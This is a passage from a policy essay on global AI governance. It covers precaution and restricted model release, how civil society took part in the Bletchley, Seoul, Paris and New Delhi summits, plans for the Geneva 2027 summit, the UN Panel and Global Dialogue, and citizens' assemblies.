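Restricted release creates its own inequality. Suppose a model is very good at finding flaws in software, and its developer lets a few large companies and government agencies use it first so they can repair their systems before attackers get a similar model. Everyone benefits when those users fix widely used software, such as an operating system. But a Barbadian bank may also run programs that a local contractor wrote, and nobody with access has any reason to check them. When similar models become widely available,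 the bank will be one of the easier targets.

Access to a restricted AI model can depend on politics as well as safety, as Britain found in 2026. A country that can't examine the model must also trust the owner's account of how dangerous it is.

Open release has been one way around this dependence. Anthony and colleagues credit it with lowering barriers for smaller developers, and report that developers in India had built at least six language models for local use by 2024. SeaLLM and SEA-LION, two models for Southeast Asia, covered ten and eleven regional languages. A rule against releasing the most capable models openly would leave local developers to adapt weaker ones. However, a developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded it, so a mistake about its dangers is irreversible. Open release of a model with dangerous abilities is therefore one of the clearest cases for precaution,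 even though poorer countries would bear part of the burden.

Self-interest makes the problem worse. Sunstein says that European farmers appealed to precaution to hold back American competitors who used genetically modified crops. A leading AI company could support strict rules for a similar reason, since it can afford the tests they require and a start-up in Nairobi can't.

Andy Stirling, who studies technology policy at the University of Sussex, replies in *Precaution in the Governance of Technology* (2016) that people can manipulate any principle, and that precaution more often works against established interests. He lists asbestos, tobacco and leaded petrol among the cases in which interested parties exploited uncertainty about harm. His reply is less convincing for restricted AI models. The asbestos industry wanted to keep selling, so caution cost it money. A developer that restricts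 a model can gain commercially from caution, because it keeps the model, may use it in its own work, and often chooses who else can have it.

The best response is to separate the decision to restrict a model from the decision about who gets early access. A safety institute might agree that a model is too dangerous for general release without accepting the developer's list of early users. Early access could go to organisations with the most to protect and the weakest defences, including banks and hospitals in small countries. Where local staff couldn't use the model safely, a trusted institute could check their software for them. Each restriction should also expire on a set date unless someone justifies extending it.

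### Stirling's case for wider participation

Stirling argues that precaution is better understood as a way of reaching a decision than as a decision rule, which is how critics mistakenly see it. It can lead to a licence, monitoring, a warning label or a compensation scheme as well as a ban. It should apply to every option, including doing nothing, so that the harm of delay is part of the inquiry from the beginning. He describes precaution as steering innovation rather than stopping it, because restricting one technology helps its rivals, as limits on nuclear power help renewable energy.

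Participation matters because of what experts don't know. Stirling distinguishes four conditions:

- **Risk:** people know the possible outcomes and how likely they are.
- **Uncertainty:** they know the outcomes but not the probabilities.
- **Ambiguity:** they disagree about what the outcomes are or which of them matter.
- **Ignorance:** they don't know all the outcomes, so something may surprise them.

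The two-region example assumes odds of 1 in 1,000, so it treats everything as risk. With frontier AI, nobody has a long record of similar accidents from which to calculate such odds, and people disagree about whether losing a language or a job should count alongside a cyberattack. More calculation by the same experts can't settle this kind of ambiguity, because it is partly a dispute about values. More calculation can't do much about ignorance either, but a nurse or a bank clerk may notice a problem that no specialist thought to look for.

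Stirling (2012), in *Opening Up the Politics of Knowledge and Power in Bioscience*, describes public engagement as a way to be more rigorous as well as more democratic. An essay from IIED, a development research institute, argues that officials too often treat wider participation as a "bolt-on" to expert assessment.

Others share this understanding of precaution. *The Precautionary Principle for Shift-Work Research and Decision-Making* lists four common elements of the principle: preventive action, a shifted burden of proof, a search for alternatives and more public participation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* includes procedural interpretations as well as standards of evidence and rules for choosing actions.

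Still, Stirling is describing precaution as it ought to be, and he admits that real precautionary practice has many flaws. Principle 15 by itself doesn't mention participation, and neither do Stewart's four versions, so a government could follow any of them with a closed committee of engineers. Stirling gives good reasons to include more people, but a government that adopts a precautionary rule won't necessarily do so.

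### Which criticisms defeat precaution?

The harm caused by delay is the only objection that can justify rejecting a precautionary rule outright. It justifies rejecting the prohibitory version as a general policy for AI, because people can be seriously harmed by going without a system as well as by using it. It also justifies rejecting any particular delay that fails Steel's consistency test. The objection does not apply to Principle 15, which covers only cost-effective measures, because a measure that does more harm than good is not cost-effective.

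The other criticisms are reasons to change the procedure, because they concern who decides, which harms evaluators look for, who runs the tests and who holds a model in the meantime. Abandoning precaution would leave all of these choices to the developer. The exception is a restriction that has no end date and mainly benefits those who still have access. It should be rejected even if its supporters call it precautionary.

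A better procedure could start from Principle 19. When a model crossed a threshold, the developer's home government would notify the states that an accident could seriously affect and share the testers' best estimate of the danger. Each state would reply with its own estimates of what it would lose by waiting and what it would lose in an accident, and say who had supplied them. The decision-makers would publish how they had used the replies and set a date to review the decision.

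States would have to prepare much of this in advance, because a government that starts checking its hospitals' backup systems only after the notice arrives will probably reply too late.

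## What say did civil society and the public have at the AI summits?

Host governments decided who could attend each of the first four AI summits, and governments negotiated the final texts. Civil society, meaning organisations outside government and business such as charities, unions and campaign groups, could take part only in the ways the host allowed. Hosts have offered more ways to take part since 2023, but it is very hard to find a sentence in any summit declaration that was included because civil society asked for it.

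Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026) compare all four summits in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*. They aren't neutral, since this is an opinion essay and they run a project that campaigns for more participation. But their claims about access are specific, and they credit India for what it did better than earlier hosts. The table combines their account with official attendance lists and statements.

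| | Bletchley 2023 | Seoul 2024 | Paris 2025 | New Delhi 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | 28 and the EU | 27 and the EU signed the ministers' statement | Over 100 attended, about 60 signed | More than 90 signed |
| Who chose the civil society guests | Britain | South Korea and Britain | France | India, which also let the public in |
| What those guests could do | Join discussions, in small numbers | Join the ministers' day, in small numbers | Sit on a steering committee and in working groups, with restricted access to the main event | Join working groups and run official sessions, but not attend on the prime minister's day |
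| Public consultation | Preparatory events and online questions | Unclear | Online, with over 11,000 people | Written suggestions through a government website |

### Bletchley and the case for a small meeting

Three of the 28 countries at Bletchley were African (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda) and two were Latin American (Brazil and Chile). The British government's attendance list put universities and civil society into one category of roughly 45 bodies, most from rich countries. The category included some well-known critics of AI companies, such as the AI Now Institute, but no trade unions.

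Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals sent Prime Minister Rishi Sunak an open letter coordinated by the Trades Union Congress, the Open Rights Group and the campaign group Connected by Data. The signatories complained that the summit had marginalised the workers and communities AI affects most, and that it was preoccupied with remote existential risks when algorithms were already depriving people of jobs and loans. Connected by Data also organised a People's Panel of randomly chosen members of the public alongside the summit.

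The British government said it wanted a small group for a focused discussion of frontier AI, and that other forums already covered the wider harms. This argument is reasonable, and a small meeting on a narrow subject probably also made it easier to get the United States and China to sign the same declaration. But the argument only explains why there were few seats. Britain could have given five of them to unions and patient groups without making the meeting larger.

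The critics also disagreed with each other. Members of PauseAI, who want to halt the development of more powerful models, demonstrated outside Bletchley because they thought governments were taking extreme risks too lightly, while the letter's signatories thought governments were giving those risks too much attention. A host who promises to invite "civil society" still has to decide which of these groups to hear, and can easily pick the ones that agree with the agenda.

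### Seoul and Paris

Leaders at the second summit adopted a declaration on "Safe, Innovative and Inclusive AI" in an online session. Ten countries and the European Union took part, and none of the countries was in Africa or Latin America. Participation was broader at the ministers' meeting the next day.

Before the Paris summit, young campaigners from countries including India, Ghana, Nigeria and Kenya wrote a report for Encode, a youth organisation that works on AI policy. Podar, Baffour and colleagues, in *Bridging the International AI Governance Divide*, suggest three reasons why a country might be missing from a summit:

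- The host didn't invite it.
- It lacked the staff and money to contribute.
- The agenda had little to do with its concerns.

They don't say which reason applied to which country, though each has a different remedy. A country that wasn't invited needs an invitation, which costs almost nothing. A ministry with two people working on AI needs funding and advance notice. A country that finds the agenda irrelevant may stay away even if the host pays for everything.

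Podar and colleagues propose that after each summit, hosts ask governments that did not attend to comment on its resolutions and suggest topics for the next one. This would take few resources, but those governments would be commenting on a text that others had already signed. Consulting them on a draft would take about the same resources and give them a chance to change the text.

They also give hosts a selfish reason to include more countries, since weak regulation in one place can hurt people elsewhere. In 2008, contaminated Chinese milk powder harmed more than 300,000 children, and 24 countries in Africa, Latin America and Asia banned the products. The example supports cooperation between regulators more than it supports seats for civil society, because a government could fix its food inspections without inviting civil society groups to a summit.

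France did more than the earlier hosts to collect outside opinions. Its partners consulted more than 11,000 members of the public and about 200 organisations online, and a steering committee included members from outside government. Hickok and colleagues judge that the working groups had "variable impact". The organisers settled the summit's main themes, including the future of work and AI in the public interest, before they consulted the public, so the presence of these themes in the final statement is poor evidence that the public put them there.

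Access Now, a digital rights group, called the Paris summit a missed opportunity for human rights. On the opening day, the French philosopher Éric Sadin held a counter-summit in a Paris theatre where people described what AI was doing to their occupations, but the event gave them no way to take part in the negotiations.

### Did New Delhi change influence or only attendance?

India was the first host from the Global South, and participation there was much easier. The government set up working groups and published their results. It accredited events before the summit, put civil society sessions on the main programme and let the public attend. One side event drew more than 400 experts from universities, civil society, companies and governments, according to an essay by people who helped organise it.

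The summit was closed to civil society on the day Prime Minister Narendra Modi spoke to heads of state and senior executives. Hickok and colleagues conclude that the host set the terms of inclusion without negotiating them. More importantly, they find that the summit did little to connect outside discussions to decisions. Security might explain the exclusion that day, but it doesn't explain this weak connection.

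The British computer scientist Wendy Hall called the summit too big, with "not enough actual real debate", in a session transcribed in Digital Watch's *From Technical Safety to Societal Impact Rethinking AI Governanc* (2026). She was due on three panels at the same time. She also complained that almost all the leaders who had spoken the day before were men, and could remember only one female chief executive. Hall has advised the UN on AI and had no trouble getting in, so a first-time visitor from a small organisation probably found it even harder to have a proper discussion.

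The New Delhi summit's declaration emphasises wider access to AI resources, locally relevant innovation and national sovereignty, which earlier summits had treated as side issues. The Indian government, as host, was responsible for most of this change, though Indian civil society may have influenced the government beforehand. The declaration leaves out human rights protections and any means of tracking whether countries keep their promises, both of which many civil society groups wanted.

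To determine whether an outside group changed a declaration, a researcher would need the group's proposal, a draft from before the proposal arrived, and the final text. An explanation from the negotiators would also help. Without these, similar wording proves little. The Bletchley declaration acknowledges that civil society has a role in AI safety, the Paris statement calls for inclusion, and the New Delhi declaration endorses cooperation among many kinds of participants. Many organisations could have suggested such phrases, and diplomats could have written them without outside input.

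Hickok and colleagues call this a "participation paradox", because civil society gets more invitations to speak on panels while others still set the agenda and make the decisions. On the evidence so far, the New Delhi summit greatly increased attendance and gave one large developing country, India, control of the agenda for a year, but nobody has shown that it gave affected communities more influence over the outcome.

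### Why people can't attend

Many of the people who attended the 2026 summit in New Delhi will find Geneva harder to reach. Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* (2026) summarises the obstacles that participants from five regions described at a workshop in May 2026. Consulates refuse visas, travel is expensive, and the organisations that know most about AI's effects on people's lives can rarely afford a city like Geneva. English-only documents and sessions exclude others.

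These problems make each other worse. Most African citizens need a Schengen visa for Switzerland. The earliest they can apply is six months before the trip, or late December 2026 for this summit. They usually have to show an invitation and proof that someone will pay for the trip. An organisation that gets its invitation in May may therefore miss the summit even if its place is funded.

Late planning has been a problem since the first summit, which Britain announced only five months ahead. The summits have no permanent secretariat and no regular method for choosing hosts, so civil society groups have had to start again with each new government. Switzerland has given more notice, publishing its dates almost a year in advance.

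The number of meetings is another barrier. The UN's Dialogue will meet in New York in May 2027, and the Geneva summit follows in June. A small group that wants to attend both needs two visas and two sets of flights within about six weeks. Latin American participants in the workshop said that the growing number of overlapping processes had become a problem. Larger organisations can send different people to each meeting, so additional meetings can add to the influence they already have.

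### MAP-AI and the requests to Switzerland

The workshop was part of Multistakeholder Approaches to Participation in AI Governance (MAP-AI), a project run by the people who wrote the essay. The Centre for Communication Governance at National Law University Delhi started it in 2025 with the Global Network Initiative, an alliance of companies, academics, investors and human rights groups. The two organisations first used it to help civil society take part in the New Delhi summit.

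More than 65 people joined the May workshop online, along with officials from Switzerland's Federal Office of Communications (BAKOM). The organisers had originally planned to meet in Zambia. The participants' requests fall into three main groups:

1. **Paid travel.** They wanted a dedicated fund for civil society and active help with visas, and participants from the Global South called this a precondition for everything else.
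2. **Remote access.** People should be able to take part from other time zones, with documents and important sessions in languages besides English.
3. **A formal role in setting the agenda.** Civil society should help choose the topics, and Switzerland should explain how it used what people told it.

For the third request, several participants cited the UN's Internet Governance Forum, where open groups work on a subject between annual meetings. They also wanted Swiss officials to visit regional gatherings, such as Africa's internet governance forum, instead of waiting for people to come to Geneva, and they asked for a public register of summit promises.

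Paid travel is the easiest to grant. If flights, a hotel and a visa cost 4,000 Swiss francs per person, bringing 100 people would cost 400,000 francs, or about 7% of the 6 million that the main event is expected to cost. Deciding who picks the 100 is harder. If Switzerland alone chose them, they would owe their places to the host, as their counterparts did in New Delhi.

Giving civil society groups a role in setting the agenda would cost less than funding their travel, and would matter more. With a place on the programme committee, a data workers' association could get working conditions onto the programme without sending anyone to Geneva. Paying for its president's flight would achieve less if the organisers then gave her ten minutes on a panel about something else. Because these groups are unelected, they would need only a right to propose items and get a public answer, not a veto over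 the agenda.

MAP-AI is now trying to prepare proposals early enough to be useful. *Multistakeholder Approaches to Participation in AI Governance (MAP-AI) Solicits Applications* (Tewari, 2026) describes three working groups, on safe and trusted AI, global governance, and infrastructure. They meet online every month from October 2026 to June 2027. The group on safe and trusted AI may propose definitions of "unacceptable risk and harm" that start from communities' experience, which is close to what Liz Orembo wants from an African safety institute. Orembo's colleague Pria Chetty co-leads the infrastructure group.

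The groups will send their proposals to the Dialogue and the Geneva summit, but neither event's organizers have promised to answer them. Members are also volunteers, which suits a university lecturer or a salaried policy officer much better than a data worker who loses income for every hour she spends in a meeting. MAP-AI could easily end up with good regional coverage but very few people from the communities it wants to help.

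### What Switzerland has committed to

By early December 2026, Switzerland had promised openness in general terms. At the first Dialogue in July, Albert Rösti, the minister responsible, called for a "genuinely multi-stakeholder" process (Swissinfo, *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance*, 2026). He also made participation by developing countries a focus for 2027.

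The most concrete promise is a series of preparatory events called Road to Geneva. According to BAKOM's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), these will include consultations open to governments, businesses, researchers and civil society. But the Swiss government has already chosen the summit's two priorities and its motto, "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The consultations can still influence what happens under these very broad headings.

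Outsiders had some chance to comment before that. Digital Watch's *ICT4Peace hosts workshop to support preparations for Geneva 2027 AI Summit* describes a workshop in Zurich on 1 April, which about 40 people from government, business, universities and civil society attended at the Swiss government's invitation. Anyone else could answer similar questions through an online form, and the organisers sent the government a report on both. This was a useful start, but an online form mostly reaches people who already follow Swiss AI policy.

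Some later events have reached a wider public than others. A roundtable in Bengaluru on 1 December brought together officials, researchers, academics and technology experts, according to Business News This Week's *India and Switzerland Explore Partnership to Build*. Community groups and unions aren't on that list, though some may have attended.

Neither BAKOM's August announcement nor the government's press release two days earlier mentions the workshop's three requests: paid travel, remote participation and a formal agenda role for civil society. The press release, the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), does rule out sponsors' money influencing the agenda or the political results. This safeguard is useful because the government plans to ask companies to help pay for the event.

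Companies will have other ways to be heard. cash.ch's *Rösti möchte KI-Gipfel als Rahmen für Debatte in der Schweiz* (2026) reports that Rösti mainly wants to show how attractive Switzerland is to AI businesses, and that he wants only minimal regulation. According to Blick's *Albert Rösti pocht weiter auf minimale KI-Regulierungen* (2026), he told the newspaper that Swiss direct democracy can cushion the risks without too many rules. That may reassure Swiss voters, who can force a referendum on a law they dislike, but a bank customer in Barbados has no such protection.

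Switzerland also wants a smaller political event than India's, with ministers for AI instead of heads of state. Rösti says this will allow concrete discussions, and Blick's *Genève recevra le plus grand sommet mondial sur l'IA en 2027* gives cost as the reason. The choice might help civil society, since ministers need less security than presidents, so the organisers would have less reason to close the building for a day.

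The planned result of the Swiss summit is a joint declaration, which governments would develop further at the United Arab Emirates summit a year later. If Switzerland published the draft in spring 2027 and recorded its replies to comments, outsiders could finally check whether their proposals had changed the text.

Members of all six groups in the Swiss parliament proposed a motion asking for more resources for the summit, a focus on global AI risks and results that people can verify. Gerhard Andrey, one of its sponsors, wrote in November that the government now recommends accepting it (Inside IT's *Parldigi direkt*). The government rejected a separate motion to use the summit to begin work on a binding agreement about severe risks. The extra resources could pay for travel and interpreters for civil society groups. But the sponsors are mainly concerned about extreme risk, and these groups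 would have to compete for the money with experts on testing and security.

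## How do the UN Panel and Dialogue take in local views?

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance received more than 1,500 written submissions before its first session in July 2026, and two ambassadors decided what to do with them. The UN's scientific Panel is harder for outsiders to reach, because local knowledge enters mostly through its members or published research.

### What the resolution allows

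The General Assembly adopted Resolution 79/325 without a vote in August 2025 and limited the Panel and the Dialogue to non-military AI. *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (UN General Assembly, 2025), the text of the resolution, calls for one summary report a year from the Panel, plus optional shorter briefs. The reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the Panel can report, for example, that a translation tool fails in Tigrinya, but it can't tell a health ministry to stop using the tool.

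The Panel reviews existing research rather than conducting its own, but it may set up working groups and consult outside experts informally. These provisions are the closest the resolution comes to a channel for local evidence.

The Dialogue lasts up to two days a year. The President of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs, one from a developing country and one from a developed country. The co-chairs choose the main topics and write a summary afterwards, which gives them much of a summit host's power to set the agenda.

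### Who sits on the Panel?

Under the resolution, the Secretary-General had to hold an open call with published criteria and recommend 40 people for the General Assembly to appoint. He had to look for expertise in AI and related fields, a mix of disciplines, and a balance of regions and genders. He also had to consider governments' nominations and candidates from countries at different levels of technological development. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN. Members must disclose conflicts of interest when they apply and throughout their term.

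The Panel had more than 2,600 candidates, according to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI*, or about 65 for each place. The nationality cap means that members come from at least 20 countries, so Americans and Chinese can't take all the places. The resolution sets no regional quotas. The eight members from African countries make up a fifth of the Panel, close to Africa's share of the world's population.

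Panel members serve for three years in a personal capacity, so they take no instructions and can criticise their own governments without losing their seats. But nobody at home authorised them to act as representatives, and nobody there can remove them. Vukosi Marivate, for example, probably knows more about how AI handles African languages than any diplomat at the UN, but speakers of Tigrinya didn't choose him and he isn't accountable to them. The regional balance affects what the Panel is likely to know, but it doesn't make members representatives of their regions.

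The expertise rule also keeps people out. The term "related fields" was broad enough to admit the journalist Maria Ressa, who co-chairs the Panel, but a data worker with ten years' experience and no publications would probably have had little chance against 2,600 other candidates.

### How a submission reaches the summary

Suppose an association of data workers in Nairobi had wanted the first Dialogue to discuss non-disclosure agreements. Its request would have gone through five steps:

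1. **The form.** The co-chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, called for written inputs on a standard form. It asked what would make the Dialogue a success and whether the proposed themes had missed anything. The OECD (2026) had at most 300 words for the second answer, and so would the data workers.
2. **Consultations.** From January 2026, the UN also held consultations online and in different regions. MAP-AI, the civil society project that is now preparing proposals for Geneva, used its turn to ask for a clear focus on the needs of the Global Majority.
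3. **Themes.** The co-chairs settled on four: AI's opportunities and wider effects, gaps in access and capacity, safe AI and compatible rules, and human rights. They had already drafted themes when they asked for inputs, as IISD's *UN Calls for Inputs to Global Dialogue on AI Governance* shows. The association could have put its problem under human rights, but it had little chance of adding a theme on labour.
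4. **Speaking.** Governments signed up through the UN's system for delegations, and everyone else used an online form, as López and Tammsaar (2026), in *Thematic Co-Leads for the Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, explained. In the thematic sessions, a discussion came first and the people who had signed up spoke after it.
5. **The summary.** The co-chairs released 18 pages on 8 September.

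Speaking time was the tightest constraint. Three minutes for each of the 163 government delegations would have taken just over eight hours, and the same for the more than 1,000 other organisations attending would have taken another 50. Some outsiders still had prominent roles, such as the Association for Progressive Communications, which gave a keynote address at the closing plenary (APC, 2026). Stakeholders could also apply to co-chair a thematic discussion, but the United Nations wanted a "senior representative or equivalent", which suits a large NGO better than a village council.

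The result was very general. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas in which the co-chairs saw views converging:

- AI has great promise as well as risks, and countries need capacity and not only access.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills still determine which countries benefit.
- Human rights, and especially the protection of children, matter throughout the life of an AI system.
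- Nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN is a good place to cooperate.

None of these mentions workers' conditions. Participants did discuss harms along AI's supply chain, from mines to data work, and *From the AI Accountability Gap to a Global Accountability Infrastructure* (Venturini and Meira, 2026) counts acknowledging them as an achievement in itself. So the association might have heard its problem discussed in Geneva but not found it among the points of agreement.

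Even powerful participants didn't get everything they asked for. The European Union wanted a new name for the human rights theme and more time for sessions that mixed governments with other groups, according to The Brussels Times' *EU urges UN AI dialogue to unite global rules, avoid system clashes*. The co-chairs didn't use the name the EU proposed. So if the programme leaves out a community group's proposal, that alone doesn't show that the co-chairs discriminated against small groups.

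### Did people want safety or capacity first?

Governments were the only group whose submissions put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026), which reproduces a UN press release. The apparent split between governments and the other groups depends on how the UN made the ranking.

The figures probably come from a question that let each respondent name up to four priorities. The question appears in a submission published by the UN's Internet Governance Forum (IGF). If the UN simply counted the answers, the ranking shows the order of the themes but not the gaps between them. For example, if 70% of governments chose capacity-building and 68% chose safety, and the figures for universities were reversed, the two groups would have different first choices but almost identical views. Unlike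 an opinion poll, the ranking is based on respondents who chose to take part, and a one-person charity counted as much as a large alliance.

"Safety" was also a broad category. The UN's theme combined it with security, trustworthiness and compatible rules. Five civil society coalitions use the word in Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026) to cover both deepfake abuse of women and AI systems that work badly for some groups in hospitals and courts. Many respondents who put safety first may have been thinking of deployment risks like these rather than frontier models escaping control.

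Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, report that more than half of the written submissions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent more than any other group. The preference therefore shouldn't be dismissed as a rich-country view. However, Asia and Africa have over three-quarters of the world's people, so they may still have been underrepresented. Only a breakdown by region within each group could show whether African charities, for example, agreed with European ones.

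Governments have an interest in capacity-building because they would receive much of the money and training. But the goals of capacity-building and AI safety overlap. Bąk, Sarin and Mak (2026) argue in *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture* that safe AI is impossible without trained regulators, judges and procurement officials.

### How many people attended?

The attendance figures conflict. The co-chairs told reporters on the opening day that there were more than 4,000 participants, according to the United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on the European Journal of International Law's blog, EJIL: Talk!, gives more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states. A figure of 2,200 people from over 100 countries has also circulated.

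The best figures, from the co-chairs' summary, are more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, as reported in CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The co-chairs finished the summary two months after the session, when they had time to check, and the United Nations' *Save the Date* repeats the number of countries. The higher totals may include people who registered but did not attend, and the higher country counts may include places that sent a researcher or a campaigner but no government delegation.

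Even on the lower figures, about five in six UN member states sent a delegation. The most important absence was the United States, which Aneja and Gupta describe as staying outside the Dialogue or on its edge. Most leading frontier developers are based there, so community groups could spend a lot of effort reaching a forum that those developers' home government largely ignores.

### Equal seats and unequal power

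The UN says that developing countries take part in the Dialogue with full standing to shape its outcomes, not as observers. For states, this is an advantage over the ten-member Network. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that this formal equality gives the Dialogue its legitimacy but also makes agreement harder, because participants tend to settle for what nobody opposes. The four areas of convergence support this argument.

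Civil society groups from the Global South want more than equal seats. The Global Digital Justice Forum asked the Dialogue to recognise "common but differentiated responsibilities", a principle from environmental law. Under it, all states share a duty, but those that are richer or did more to cause the problem must do more. The Forum's reason is that the South bears most of the lasting effects of extraction in the digital economy. If governments applied the principle to AI testing, the United States might pay for tests in Caribbean creoles while Barbados supplied the speakers. The Forum also wants protection for local and Indigenous knowledge.

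Under its proposal, a country's share of the costs would not affect its say in decisions. Rich states may well resist paying the most when they have only one voice among 193. Climate negotiators have argued about this principle for decades, but it has survived.

The Global South Alliance (GSA, 2026) asked the UN to distinguish civil society organisations from other "non-state stakeholders", because stakeholders in that category don't have equal power, access or influence. For example, the category puts OpenAI and an association of data workers on the same list of speakers, but OpenAI can also meet ministers privately, so a three-minute speaking slot matters much less to it. Separate speaking time for civil society would help, but the UN would still need a way to stop well-funded international NGOs from taking most of it.

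The five coalitions found that women and Indigenous Peoples were underrepresented at the first session, and that governments had few chances to talk directly with other participants. They give no numbers, and they have an interest in asking for more access. But they also praise the co-chairs' stewardship and commitment to diverse participation, which makes their criticism more credible.

### The split over human rights

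A post on EJIL: Talk! compared governments' statements to the Dialogue and found that several never mentioned human rights, dignity or freedom, including those of Japan, Türkiye and the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay, by contrast, called for AI grounded in international human rights law. The post concludes that governments don't share a rights-based approach to AI, and that wider access to the technology, along with the ability to govern it, is a more promising basis for agreement.

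The evidence suggests a split, but a state that doesn't mention human rights in a short speech doesn't necessarily oppose them. Japan, for example, is unlikely to object to human rights law. Uruguay belongs to the Group of 77, so the bloc's statement doesn't show what each member thinks. The General Assembly had also listed human rights among the Dialogue's subjects, and no state forced a vote.

The choice of words still matters to affected communities. Indigenous peoples invoke their rights when they ask to be consulted, and other people invoke theirs when they seek a remedy after an automated system cuts off their benefits. If the next Dialogue agrees only on access to technology, a government could comply by buying computers without consulting anyone.

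### Nobody has to use the evidence

The most serious complaint is about how the Dialogue uses local evidence. Aneja and Gupta want formal pathways for evidence from affected communities to shape the Dialogue's priorities, findings and recommendations. They write that this evidence is currently an input into a process whose terms senior officials largely set. The resolution supports their reading, because it requires the co-chairs to write a summary but not to answer submissions or explain what they left out.

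They also want community evidence to have as much legitimacy as scientific work, which is reasonable for a careful local study but not for a single anecdote.

Bąk and his co-authors made similar demands a week before the session. They asked for a formal route for evidence, named people in charge of each workstream and a regular reporting cycle. They also suggested learning from the Universal Periodic Review, in which governments examine each other's human rights records. Before each review, UN staff summarise submissions from civil society, and the summary becomes one of the official documents that governments discuss.

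If each reply took half an hour, four full-time staff could meet a duty to reply to 1,500 submissions in about five weeks. This would still be difficult because the resolution asks the Secretary-General to support both bodies within existing resources. The co-chairs could instead publish the main proposals under each theme and say what they did with them. The Panel could use its power of informal consultation to ask community researchers for evidence before it drafts its next report. Neither change would need a new resolution.

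### What changes in May 2027

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. On 16 October 2026 the President of the General Assembly appointed its co-chairs, Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea. Saint Kitts and Nevis has about 50,000 people and is not in the Network, but its ambassador will help choose the Dialogue's topics, which is more influence over the agenda than any summit has given so small a country.

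The main change, already set out in the 2025 resolution, is that the new co-chairs must hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings" about the priorities for governing AI. The co-chairs have to take other groups' contributions into account, but the agreement will be among governments only. The data workers in Nairobi may therefore achieve more by persuading Kenya's diplomats in the months before the session than by flying to New York for two days.

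The five coalitions have asked for help with visas, at least two weeks' notice of changes to panels, and a way to contribute for people who can't attend or speak. By November, the UN had announced none of these on its page for the 2027 session, nor any formal route for evidence from communities. The resolution encourages donors to pay travel costs for participants from developing countries, but doesn't require anyone to.

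In its session starting in September 2027, the General Assembly will review the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that led to both bodies, and may decide whether to continue them. If it renews their terms, governments could require both bodies to respond to evidence from affected communities.

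## Can citizens' assemblies influence global decisions on AI?

Most people who speak at AI summits or at the Dialogue work for a government, a company or an organisation that can spare someone to attend. A citizens' assembly brings in other people, whom organisers choose by lottery so that the group resembles a population. The members hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations.

Two global climate assemblies and a small citizens' panel alongside the Bletchley summit have tried to influence international meetings. Taking part seems to have been worthwhile for the members, but there is no good evidence that any of the three changed what governments decided.

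### How an assembly works

Suppose a health ministry asks an assembly when hospitals should use AI to translate medical instructions. The process usually has five steps:

1. **Lottery.** The organisers invite several thousand people at random. Most decline or don't reply, and the rest form a pool.
2. **Quotas.** A second draw picks perhaps 100 people from the pool, so that the group matches the population on traits such as age, gender, income and region.
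3. **Evidence.** Members hear from doctors, patients, interpreters and developers, and can ask for other witnesses.
4. **Facilitated discussion.** Members talk in small groups, and a facilitator stops a few people from dominating.
5. **Recommendations.** Members draft proposals and vote on them, and the ministry decides what to do.

Whoever picks the question and the witnesses can steer the result, so a careful organiser lets an independent group check both. Quotas can correct for a pool with too many graduates, but it is harder to correct for trust in institutions, which is probably higher among people who give up several weekends for an assembly than among people who throw the invitation away.

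A data worker picked by lottery doesn't need good English or a contact among the organisers, as long as someone pays for her time and an interpreter. Being picked doesn't authorise her to speak for other data workers, who didn't choose her and can't remove her. The assembly can claim only that a similar group that heard the same evidence would probably reach similar conclusions.

### The Citizens' Track

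Researchers from four British organisations want to make assemblies a permanent part of AI governance. University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026) describes the white paper that they published on 6 July, as the first Dialogue opened. Their Citizens' Track has three parts:

- **Local assemblies** let communities discuss AI close to home. Connected by Data's *Towards a Citizens Track on AI Governance* distinguishes short community conversations, longer community assemblies and formal citizens' assemblies.
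- **A transnational assembly** brings together people from many countries.
- **Docking points** are places in an official process where the results of these assemblies come in.

In *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Tim Davies of Connected by Data gives examples of docking points for citizens' assemblies. He suggests letting assemblies comment on the Dialogue's agenda beforehand, giving them slots on the main programme, and tracking how their input shaped the discussion. He also suggests live video links through which members of local assemblies could question experts at the Dialogue.

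In a full cycle, the co-chairs might publish a question about medical translation in the autumn. Local assemblies would discuss it over the winter, the transnational assembly would turn their findings into a few recommendations, and governments would debate these in May. The co-chairs would then publish a summary of which recommendations governments supported and why governments rejected the others.

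The proposal is weakest at its last step, which matters most. In *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, Davies describes docking points as space "to hear, consider and engage with" evidence from public deliberations. An official could meet that description by listening briefly. A stronger docking point would require a named person to reply in writing by a fixed date.

The 2024 report *Global Citizen Deliberation on Artificial Intelligence* offered a wider set of five approaches, including online tools for gathering opinions, local dialogues that feed into global processes, a citizens' review of a global meeting, and citizen rapporteurs who sit in on discussions. Davies, who co-wrote the report, summarises it with Colom in *The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Must Give Citizens a Real Seat* (2025).

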